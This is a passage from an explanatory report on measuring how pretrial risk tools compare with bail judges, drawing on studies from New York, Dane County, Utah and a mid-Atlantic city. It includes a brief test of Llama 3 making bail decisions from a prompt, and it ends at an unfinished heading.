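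New York has some evidence on this, though from a different tool and a later period. *Death at Rikers* (New York Focus, 2021) reports that the city's statistical tool for predicting who would return to court recommended release without bail or supervision for 74% of defendants accused of violent felonies in the last quarter of 2020. Judges routinely detained people whom the tool rated as likely to return. They may have been worried about violence, which the tool did not predict, or about press coverage. In either case, simulating the tool's recommendations would have forecast the jail population poorly.

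### When a judge's decisions amount to a prediction mistake

A judge who disagrees with the model may not have made a bad forecast. The judge may be more lenient with young defendants on principle, or may know something that isn't in the file. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that allows for both. Under this test, a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted preferences and private information could explain the decisions of a judge whose forecasts were accurate on average for people with the same recorded facts.

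A judge who cares only about missed court dates and needless detention should detain people whose risk is above some cutoff and release those below it. The judge can choose any cutoff, and can choose a different one for some groups, such as younger defendants. But among people who are alike in every way that affects the cutoff, the judge should not detain someone at lower risk while releasing someone at higher risk.

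Testing whether a judge applies a single risk cutoff requires a limit on how risky the detained people could have been, and the decisions of more lenient judges provide one. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, the judge releases 80 of every 100, and 4 of those released miss court. The most lenient judges release 97 of every 100, and 5 miss court. Even if the 3 people they detained would all have missed court, at most 8 in 100 of this group would. So at most 4 of the 20 people the first judge detained would have missed court, or 20%. Now suppose that the same judge releases people from the riskiest tenth, of the same race and age group, and 35% of them miss court. A single cutoff can't explain both choices, even if the judge had extra information.

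Rambachan and Ludwig ran this test on the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom heard at least 5,000. They repeated it with different assumptions about which facts could affect a judge's cutoff:

| Facts that may change the judge's cutoff | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once. Without it, about half of the judges fail. The estimate of "at least 20%" is the lowest figure in the table, five judges out of 25. It is a minimum because the test assumes the most favorable case about what judges knew, so a judge who passes may still forecast badly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported that algorithms would be "20% more accurate", but the 20% is the share of judges who fail the test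 and does not measure how much better an algorithm would be.

The judges who failed the test treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike. Their worst errors all fell in the lowest two or highest two tenths of predicted risk, and no judge failed the test on the people in between. Most of the largest errors were in cases with Black defendants. In the terms of the earlier formula, the two ends of the risk range probably contain many cases that only the model gets right. The New York records can't show whether judges would switch in those cases.

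The test assumes that the rest of the file, such as prior missed court dates, may affect a judge's forecast but not how bad the judge thinks it would be to detain that person. Without some such restriction, preferences could explain any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig concede that unrecorded family circumstances could violate this assumption. A defendant who cares for small children may be more likely to miss court, and a judge may also be more reluctant to jail that defendant. The judge would then fail the test despite forecasting well.

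Replacing even the judges who failed with a statistical rule was not always an improvement. Rambachan and Ludwig compared the two in a hypothetical where judges always followed the rule, varying how much harm they assigned to detaining someone who would have come back. They scored both at the least favourable result the data allowed. The rule did better at most of the values they tried, but between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale it made no difference or did worse. A court would therefore have to decide how bad a needless detention is before it knew whether it wanted the rule.

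These estimates all describe decisions that judges made before 2014. *Deterrence Effects* explains that since New York's 2019 bail reform took effect in 2020, most defendants have not been eligible for money bail or pretrial detention. In most of those cases, judges now choose between release with and without supervision, so the same errors may not carry over.

### Errors in the outcomes themselves

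Even if a court could see what every defendant would have done if released, it would still have to rely on the outcomes in its records, which have faults that neither lenient judges nor random assignment can remove.

Rearrest is a proxy for crime. If 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it will look accurate when validated on the same records. In the New York sample, 29.2% of released Black defendants and 23.0% of released white defendants were arrested again. The records can't show how much of the gap comes from behaviour and how much from policing. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement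 Error*, treat this as a general problem for risk tools, since developers have to use recorded outcomes.

The choice of outcome can also change how judges score. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64%, about three times the headline figure for the same judges and decisions. Part of the increase may be because the law did not require these judges to predict new arrests.

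Missing court is closer to what the law cares about, but it is usually recorded as a single yes or no. This counts a person who mixed up the date and came in the next morning the same as a person who left the state. Suppose 15 of 100 released defendants miss court, 12 because they are disorganised and 3 because they are fleeing. A model that spots disorganised people well will score well on this measure, while a judge who detains only the people likely to flee will score badly, even though the judge may be doing what bail law intends. A text message reminder might help the other 12 more than jail would.

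These scores also mostly leave out the harm that detention does. In the New York simulations, a detained person counts as someone who did not miss court, and the only harm counted is one more person in jail. But detention also causes people to lose their jobs and makes conviction more likely. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson 2018) found that it increased the length of incarceration sentences by 42% and the court fees that defendants owed by 41%. A comparison of missed court dates includes none of these harms, so a detention counts as correct if the defendant would have missed one hearing, even if the defendant lost a job and received a sentence months longer because of it.

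*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an alternative, in which researchers assign a weight to each missed court date, new crime and detention, then compare decision rules by their totals. This counts the harm of detention, but someone has to choose the weights, and giving every detention the same weight is crude. Two rules that detain the same number of people would get the same total for detention, even if most people detained under one spent a weekend in jail and those detained under the other lost their homes.

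## A randomised trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin

Randomising a judge's access to advice doesn't reveal the missing outcomes, but it lets researchers measure whether the advice changed how often the judge was wrong. Such a trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which a statistics journal published in 2023. They knew of no previous real-world randomised trial of risk scores with judges, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the same hearings in 2025 with a method that measures the judge's errors.

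### Which hearings came with a score

A court clerk numbered cases in the order they entered the system. Only this clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not arrange for a case to get an even or an odd one. Staff then calculated the PSA for every case, but they gave the judge a printout of the PSA report, with the recommendation from the county's formula, only if the case number was even.

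At every hearing the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had work or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the incident or the defendant's record. The researchers did not have this information. The judge could also order the defendant to be monitored, take drug tests or stay away from someone, but both analyses cover only bail.

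The published results cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, counting only each person's first hearing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which uses the data to simulate other ways of assigning cases, reports that a single judge handled all of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues sometimes write of "judges", but they describe comparing the same judge's decisions with and without the PSA. Differences between judges therefore can't explain the results, but the trial tested the tool with only one judge.

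### How the judge used the advice

The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, using the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
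| Judge chose cash bail, tool chose a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% of cases with it. The difference is about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge went against the recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure comes from hearings where the judge had not seen them. The judge saw the recommendation and overrode it in 24.5% of cases with the printout. In 70% of these overrides, the judge gave a signature bond to someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail.

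The printout shifted the judge's decisions toward the tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail 15% of the time without the printout and 11% with it. These shifts almost exactly cancelled out, so the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of all cases without the printout and 25.6% with it. A researcher who looked only at these overall rates would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

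Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA's effect differed by gender. In the trial, 21% of women got cash bail without the PSA and 16% with it, compared with 26% and 28% of men. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### Measuring a change in errors without knowing the error rate

A decision is correct, as before, if it matches *Y*(0), the defendant's outcome on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the judge's false negatives and false positives into a single number that they call classification risk:

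risk = false-negative share + *ℓ* × false-positive share

Both shares are fractions of all cases. A false positive here means needless cash bail, whether or not the defendant stayed in jail. The weight *ℓ* is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. At *ℓ* = 1 the risk is the error rate, and at *ℓ* = 2 one needless cash bail is as bad as two new arrests.

The selective labels problem means that nobody can calculate this risk for the judge, with or without the PSA. The difference between the two, however, follows from the court's records in four steps:

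1. The false-negative share is visible in both groups, because the records show which defendants on signature bonds had a new arrest.
2. The false-positive share is not visible in either group, because it depends on the hidden outcomes.
3. Case numbers decided which hearings came with the printout, so defendants who would cause no trouble on a signature bond make up the same share of both groups, apart from chance. Each of them got either a signature bond (a true negative) or cash bail (a false positive). The two shares must therefore add up to the same total in both groups.
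4. If the true-negative share is one point higher with the PSA, the false-positive share must be one point lower. The true-negative share is visible.

This gives the first theorem in the paper:

risk with PSA − risk without = (change in false-negative share) − *ℓ* × (change in true-negative share)

The unknown number of harmless defendants is the same in both groups, so it drops out when one risk is subtracted from the other. A court could calculate the change in risk in a spreadsheet. Each case would score 1 if the defendant got a signature bond and had a new arrest, −*ℓ* if the defendant got a signature bond and had no new arrest, and 0 if the judge imposed cash bail. The change in risk is the average score with the PSA minus the average without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjust for age, criminal record and other facts to reduce noise, and a second theorem justifies their confidence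 intervals.

### Whether the judge made fewer mistakes

The counts from Imai and colleagues are enough to do this calculation by hand. Among the 943 defendants in cases without the PSA, 211 got a signature bond and were arrested again, and 494 got one and were not. Among the 948 in cases with the PSA, the corresponding counts were 202 and 503. The false-negative share fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The true-negative share rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so the false-positive share must have fallen by 0.7 points. The total error rate fell by 1.7 points. The table gives the same calculation for all three outcomes, without adjusting for the facts of the case.

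| Outcome | Change in false negatives | Change in false positives | Change in error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New arrest | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent arrest | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

All figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer errors with the PSA. The 2025 analysis uses a slightly updated version of the data, in which 25% of defendants had a new arrest instead of 28%, and 18% missed court instead of 29%. The exact figures would therefore differ, but the conclusion is the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the error rate, false negatives or false positives for any of the three outcomes. They also compared cases by what the tool recommended, to see whether the judge got better at overriding it, and found no clear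 improvement.

The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the intervals in the table suggest that a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. The judge agreed with the tool in 5.6 more cases per 100 when the printout was provided. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards the tool, and every move corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points. That is less than the margin of about seven points on the new-arrest estimate, so a trial of this size could easily have missed even that benefit. The result is good evidence against a large improvement but only weak evidence against a small one.

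### How well the tool would have done alone

The four steps above don't work for the tool, because it never set bail on its own. Its recommendations in each case still limit how much better or worse than the judge the tool could have been.

The comparison between judge and tool depends only on the cases where they disagree. In 20.7% of cases without the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail. The records show what these defendants did, so it is clear whether the judge or the tool was right. In another 9.4%, the judge imposed cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what the defendants would have done on a signature bond. The tool may have been wrong about all of them or right about all of them. If false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, the gap in error rates between tool and judge could lie anywhere in a range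 about 19 points wide (twice 9.4).

Randomisation narrows the range. The two groups contain the same mix of defendants, but with the PSA the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the tool recommended one (57.3% of all cases instead of 54.1%). The outcomes of those extra defendants are visible in that group. Ben-Michael and colleagues show in their third theorem that the narrowest possible range, without further assumptions, has this width:

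(1 + *ℓ*) × [share the tool would release − highest visible share with a bad outcome − highest visible share without one]

"Release" here means a signature bond. The two visible shares count only defendants for whom the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge gave one, and each is the larger of the shares in the groups with and without the PSA. The trial's counts give a range at most about 14 points wide at equal weights, before allowing for chance. The range would shrink to a single number if the judge gave a signature bond to everyone for whom the tool recommended one. Agreement between judge and tool makes the tool easier to evaluate, although cases in which the judge is more lenient than the tool do not widen the range.

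The tool would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. False negatives generally did not differ significantly, so the tool's additional bail recommendations did not clearly identify more people who were later arrested again.

The paper's heading, "PSA-Alone Decisions Are Less Accurate Than Human Decisions", is more definite than its results on overall accuracy. For new arrests, the tool's error rate was significantly higher among non-white defendants, but across all defendants the judge was clearly better only if a false positive was weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a false negative. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent arrests. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better. The tool was not clearly better than the judge at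 any weight between 0.01 and 100.

These thresholds depend partly on how common each outcome is. At weight *ℓ*, cash bail for a group of similar defendants reduces the risk only if more than *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*) of them would have had the bad outcome, or more than half at equal weights. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so very few groups could come close to half. By this measure, a judge who gave everyone a signature bond would probably make few errors, and a tool that recommends cash bail more often than the judge would almost certainly do worse.

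The scoring also uses one outcome at a time, while the tool's recommendation combines three. If the tool recommends cash bail for someone who often misses court, and that person would have missed court again but would not have had a new arrest, the new-arrest analysis counts the recommendation as a false positive. The same scoring applies to the judge, but the tool recommends cash bail more often and so has more such cases.

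The result reflects Dane County's locally chosen formula as much as the PSA scores. A formula that recommended cash bail only at the highest scores would have produced fewer false positives from the same forecasts.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the data to work out when the county should show the judge the PSA. They considered only simple rules based on the three scores, because a complicated rule is easier to fit to chance patterns in the data. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see the PSA only for defendants with a violence flag and relatively high scores for missing court and new arrest. This would lower the error rate by about one point compared with never showing it. A similar rule for when the judge should simply do what the tool recommends would gain 0.4 points under the worst-case assumptions about hidden outcomes.

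### A language model in the judge's place

The method can score any decision rule on the same hearings if researchers can compute what the rule would have decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, an open model from Meta that was already old by 2026. In a prompt they published, they told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and listed the 12 facts about the defendant that go into the PSA. They instructed it to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high and cash bail if the risks of missed court, new crime or new violent crime were too high. The model had to answer 0 or 1 and then explain its answer.

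Llama 3 had a higher overall error rate than the judge. It would have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail, both overall and in every racial and gender group examined. As with the PSA, its false negatives generally did not differ significantly from the judge's.

The set-up put Llama 3 at several disadvantages. Unlike the judge, it did not see the police officer's account or hear the lawyers. The published prompt did not include how often defendants are arrested again or what level of risk is too high, so a model that ranked defendants well could still set its cutoff too low and recommend cash bail for too many of them. Llama 3 also had to answer before giving its reasons, so it could not work through the case first. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a newer model with the full file would perform. They also don't show how a judge would respond to Llama 3's advice, because no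 judge saw it. The data and software are public, so researchers can repeat the test with newer models.

### What one judge and partial data can support

Ben-Michael and colleagues present their findings as an illustration of the method because the findings cover only around 40% of the trial's cases. More cases would narrow the intervals, but the findings would still come from one judge, and the intervals don't account for differences between judges. A judge who agreed with the tool less often at the start, or who knew less about local defendants, might gain or lose more from using it.

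The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the bail decision. A judge who told a defendant in court that the assessment showed a high risk might change how that defendant behaved. Monitoring is a more likely problem. If the printout led the judge to order monitoring for more people on signature bonds, some of them might have stayed out of trouble because of it. The analysis would then show that the judge had become better at telling defendants apart, when the judge had actually changed how the court supervised them.

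Imai and colleagues also assume that the printout in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. They found evidence consistent with this, and restricting the data to first hearings makes it more plausible. But the judge saw the PSA hundreds of times, along with the facts behind each score, and may have learned roughly how the tool weighs those facts. If so, the judge would have applied some of the tool's logic at hearings without the printout too, and the trial would understate the tool's effect.

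### When cash bail would not have prevented the arrest

In Dane County, cash bail counts as correct if the defendant would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, whether or not bail would have prevented it. Bail may often not have prevented it. In the trial's data, 29% of defendants with signature bonds had a new arrest, compared with 30% of those with cash bail below $1,000 and 14% of those with higher bail, who were presumably more likely to stay in jail. The judge chose who got which, so these numbers don't measure the effect of bail, but they do show that many people on cash bail had new arrests anyway.

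Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a way to take this into account. They divide defendants into four types by what would happen under each decision:

| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? | Correct decision under the Dane County scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Signature bond |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Signature bond |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Cash bail |
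| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Cash bail |

A risk score doesn't distinguish preventable defendants, who would have a new arrest only if released, from hopeless ones, who would have one either way. A triage score would also estimate what happens under cash bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released, and cash bail would cut the first one's chance to 10% but leave the second one's at 30%. Count a new arrest as a loss of 1 and the bail itself as a loss of 0.15. The usual risk-score approach assigns no loss to arrests after cash bail, so the expected loss is 0.15 for bail and 0.30 for release, and both defendants get bail. If arrests after bail count in full, the expected loss from bail is 0.25 for the first defendant and 0.45 for the second, so the court should release the second. The framework can also add a loss for regret, for instance when the judge imposes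 bail on someone who would not have been arrested again without it.

Nobody sees the same defendant under both decisions, so no one can say for certain which type a defendant is. Imai and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the total loss is the sum of the loss from the actual outcome and the loss from the outcome under the other decision. The average loss then depends only on how often new arrests happen under each decision, which researchers can estimate if they can fairly compare released defendants with similar defendants on cash bail.

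The researchers could not make that comparison in Dane County because they did not have everything the judge heard. They instead used a randomised trial in four Utah counties, one of a series of PSA trials with similar designs. In Utah, a judge made the first decision about release from an online file, without a hearing or any statement from a lawyer or the defendant. The file contained the charges, a police officer's account, whatever criminal records the judge looked up, and the PSA if the defendant was in the group assigned to it. The researchers obtained these materials and used a language model's internal representation of the police accounts to adjust for their content. The assumption that they saw everything relevant is more plausible here than in most courts, though it would fail if, for example, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

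The Utah data cover 9,855 first arrests. The PSA recommended release on recognizance in about 65% of these cases, close to the 64% for which it recommended a signature bond in Dane County. But the Utah judges, deciding without the PSA, released only 18% of defendants on recognizance, while the Dane County judge gave signature bonds to 75%, so the PSA was more lenient than the judges in Utah and harsher than the judge in Dane County. The PSA also had a clearer effect on the bail rate in Utah, where the share of defendants released on recognizance rose to 24% when judges saw it. The method used in Dane County would reveal little about the PSA alone in Utah, because so many defendants there got cash bail against its recommendation that the range for the gap in error rates would be about 90 points wide.

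Whether the PSA helped in Utah depends on how bad a court considers each outcome. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the wider the range of other weights for which decisions with the PSA did better, because the PSA made judges more lenient. Counting arrests that happen after cash bail also generally favoured the PSA, though for violent arrests it favoured decisions without the PSA when they left out regret. For some combinations, the data could not show whether judges did better with the PSA or without it. When the only options are release and cash bail, this comparison does not require the researchers to have seen everything the judges saw, because the PSA printout was randomly assigned. Their estimates of the best possible decision rule do require it. They have not built a triage score for any court, and a court that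 wanted one would first have to decide how bad each outcome is.

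## Which judges improve on the algorithm when they override it

One judge handled every hearing in the Dane County results, so those results can't show whether some judges override a risk tool better than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) compared 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who all saw advice from the same tool. About 90% of them did worse than the tool would have done alone, and about 10% did better. The 2023 working paper behind the article reported the same shares. The more detailed figures, such as the size of the average loss, come from that working paper, which had not been peer reviewed.

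### The city's tool and its judges

In the mid-2000s, the city became one of the first in the country to give judges a pretrial risk tool. The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016, when the city adopted a new version of the tool, to March 2020, when the city stopped using it because of the pandemic.

The tool is a local one that works similarly to the PSA. It adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, prior arrests and pending charges, and turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The recommendation is to detain if the new-arrest score is 6 and otherwise to release, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

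Judges read the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contained facts the tool didn't use, such as the defendant's race and address, a description of the charges and any warning from a pretrial officer. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
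|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 74.5% of cases | 10.0% |
| Tool recommended detention | 8.3% | 7.2% |

"Released" includes people who paid bail, and "detained" includes people who could not. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They still took the tool into account, since the share of defendants they released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

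### Separating skill from leniency

A judge may override a tool out of a wish to release more people than it would, or because the judge makes a different forecast of who is risky. To measure only the forecasting, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

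Misconduct means missing court or having a new arrest before the case ends, and both rates count only released defendants. To get the tool's rate, the researchers rank defendants by the detailed new-arrest score, which runs from 0 to 30, and suppose the court releases those with the lowest scores first until it has released the same share as the judge did. The cutoff therefore varies by judge and may differ from the one the city chose.

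Suppose a judge releases 850 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of them (16%) miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 850 defendants with the lowest scores would have reduced that number to 119 (14%), the judge's discretion added two percentage points to the misconduct rate. Another judge might release 950 people, far more than the tool recommends, but choose those with the lowest scores. That judge's misconduct rate would match the tool's at 950 releases, so the effect of discretion would be zero.

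Holding the release rate fixed also means we don't have to decide how bad each kind of error is. The tool in this example has 17 fewer false negatives than the judge, so it detains 17 more of the people who would have got into trouble. It detains 150 people in total, as the judge does, so it also detains 17 fewer of the people who would not have. It makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better at any weight *ℓ*.

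### Estimating what the tool would have achieved

Nobody knows how many of the 850 people with the lowest scores would have got into trouble if all of them had been released, because judges detained some of them. The researchers estimate the number from differences between judges, since the court's duty rota assigned judges to cases quasi-randomly within each shift and period.

Take only defendants with low scores, and suppose that three judges treated them as follows. The figures are invented.

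| | Share of low-score defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 12.0% |
| Judge 2 | 90% | 13.0% |
| Judge 3 | 95% | 13.5% |
| Everyone released | 100% | 14.0% (estimated) |

Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate. If this pattern continues up to a 100% release rate, 14% of the low-score group would commit misconduct, which is the tool's misconduct rate if the court released exactly this group. Unlike contraction, this extrapolation lets researchers evaluate the tool alone, including its releases of people whom judges detained.

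The actual study fitted lines through all 62 judges and did so at nine different score cutoffs. The table shows some of the results.

| Highest score released | Share of defendants released | Estimated misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 17 | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 18 (the city's own cutoff) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 20 | 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 23 (everyone) | 100% | 14.7% |

The researchers drew a straight line between neighboring cutoffs to cover the release rates in between. The extrapolation for low-score defendants is usually short because many judges released nearly all of them. Without the extrapolation, any detained defendant might have behaved well or badly, so the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

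### How the judges did

The judges released 82.8% of defendants. If the tool had released the same share, the table implies that about 13.5% of those released would have got into trouble, compared with 15.9% of the people the judges released. Angelova and colleagues estimate the average difference at 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or 15% of the judges' rate. A test of the tool alone would have predicted a better result than the court achieved, even though every judge could see the tool's advice.

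Judges with similar release rates differed widely around that average. Before correcting for noise, 76% of judges did worse than the tool; the correction raises the estimate to 90% (standard error 6.1). Judges heard about 600 cases each on average, so some who were slightly worse than the tool will have looked better than it by luck. Because the average judge was worse than the tool, luck made more judges wrongly appear better than it than wrongly appear worse. The correction assumes that the true differences between judges follow a bell curve, but a method without that assumption gives 92%.

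The differences between judges also last. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point further above the tool's in the earlier half were, on average, 0.69 points further above it in the later half (standard error 0.27). If the differences were only luck, the earlier half would not have predicted the later one.

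The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the same facts. It lowered estimated misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average, and about 95% of judges did worse than this model.

### Whether most judges did worse than chance

According to the study, 69% of judges did worse than a random release rule. If a court released people by lottery, their misconduct rate would match the rate among all defendants, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. The people these judges released had higher rates. Taken literally, this means the court could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate among the people it released, though more misconduct in total.

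This claim is much less certain than the finding about the tool. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14.1 percentage points, and it changes a great deal depending on which outcome and cases the researchers use.

| Analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
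| New violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
| Other cases only | 81% | 80% |
| No adjustment for shift and period | 97% | 41% |

The working paper's figures also give a reason to doubt the 14.7%. If 14.7% of all defendants would get into trouble on release, and 13.8% of those recommended for release, then the rate for those recommended for detention must be about 20%. Judges released just over half of the defendants recommended for detention, and 29% of those released got into trouble. The rate for the ones judges detained would then be only about 9%, lower than for defendants recommended for release, even though the detained defendants had more prior arrests and were more often on probation or parole than the ones judges released from the same group.

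This would be true only if judges had chosen almost exactly the wrong people. It seems more likely that the 14.7% estimate is too low. If it were 15.7%, one standard error higher, the same rough calculation would give about 23% for the detained group, and the average judge would have done about as well as a lottery. That would still be a poor result, but far fewer judges would be clearly worse than chance.

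The comparison with the tool depends less on this figure, because most judges' release rates were close to the city's cutoff, where the extrapolation is shorter. The researchers also tried extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assuming the worst beyond it. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

### What set the better judges apart

About six of the 62 judges (10%) beat the tool, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them. To compare traits, the researchers instead put 43 judges in a "low-skill" group because the data implied at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and the other 19 in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group therefore includes judges who were probably a little worse than the tool as well as the few who beat it.

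The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and misconduct rates in their cases exceeded the tool's by about 2.5 percentage points more than other judges' did. Police experience was the only significant predictor among eight personal and professional traits and override habits, so the result could partly be chance, and a court can't learn much from it about any particular judge.

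Judges in both groups also gave similar weight to the facts that the tool uses. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those facts. If the judges had followed the model's predictions exactly, the two groups would have had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the tool's. In practice, the high-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions and the low-skill judges did worse. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to "private information", meaning anything the judge knows and the tool does not use.

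The report on each defendant gives some clues about this information. Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar person without one, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although the address was a weak predictor of risk. High-skill judges were more wary of people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. But these habits explain only a small part of the gap between either group and the tool. The low-skill judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's, and everything the researchers could code from the reports, including the facts the tool uses, accounted for about one point of that. For the high-skill judges, whose rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, it accounted for almost none of the difference.

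"Private information" is therefore mostly a name for what the recorded facts don't explain. Some of that unexplained part must be luck, because the researchers sorted judges by the same misconduct rates they then compared, which makes the high-skill group look better than it is. The lasting differences between judges suggest that some of it is skill.

#### Reactions to a violent case

The clearest evidence of how bad overrides arise is how judges behave after a rare kind of case, in which police arrested the defendant for a homicide or another very serious violent felony during pretrial release. The judge hearing the case is generally not the one who released that person, and the case carries little information about the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower over the following four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth.

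After such a case, low-skill judges' release rate fell 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rate did not change. The difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance. The extra detentions were mostly of defendants whom the tool rated as low risk. Judges' release rate fell 10 points for non-white defendants, but the change for white defendants was under one point and could be chance. Misconduct among the people they still released did not detectably fall, though that estimate is imprecise.

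These overrides depend on what happened to the judge that week, so researchers could not predict them from a validation study of the tool or a test of the judge's general knowledge of risk.

#### Money, treatment and what judges say they consider

Among defendants with the same score, low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set monetary bail, which makes release depend partly on whether the defendant can pay. High-skill judges more often ordered pretrial supervision (by 13 percentage points), drug or alcohol treatment (by 9) or no contact with a victim (by 7).

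In a survey in 2021 and early 2022, 28 of the judges rated how much 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to set monetary bail. High-skill judges put less weight on race and gender, and more on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The survey is small, and judges answered it more than a year after the cases in the study, but the pattern fits the court records. Angelova and colleagues also report that the judges who beat the tool on accuracy beat it on racial fairness too. They suggest that courts could teach judges to concentrate on the few useful facts that the tool leaves out. Nobody in the study received such training, so we don't know whether it would work.

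### Assumptions about what judges want and how release works

The measure scores judges only on how well they prevent misconduct at a given release rate. This suits bail in this city better than sentencing, where judges have several lawful aims, because the city's bail judges may legally consider facts about a defendant only as they bear on the risk of missed court or new arrest. Still, judges might care more about violence than about missed court, or might not want to jail people for petty offences. The tool recommends detention for a high score even when the charge is a misdemeanour, and a judge who releases the defendant because detention seems disproportionate will look like a bad forecaster. At least three quarters of judges did worse than the tool in every analysis by outcome and by type of charge, which eases this worry but doesn't remove it, because a judge may have reasons that vary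 from one defendant to the next, such as small children at home.

A weaker point is the assumption that release conditions do not affect a defendant's behaviour. If drug treatment or supervision reduces misconduct, judges who order more of it will have lower misconduct rates without being better at deciding whom to release, and the high-skill judges did order more of it. Angelova and colleagues cite Ouss and Stevenson's finding that cash bail does not deter misconduct, but that finding does not cover treatment or supervision. The Dane County results have the same problem, but here it directly affects the explanation of why some judges do better. Their skill may lie partly in choosing conditions, for which the tool offers little guidance.

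The researchers also chose to compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so releasing too many or too few people doesn't count against the judge. A judge who detained far too many people could still beat the tool by choosing slightly better which people to detain.

### Judges facing re-election

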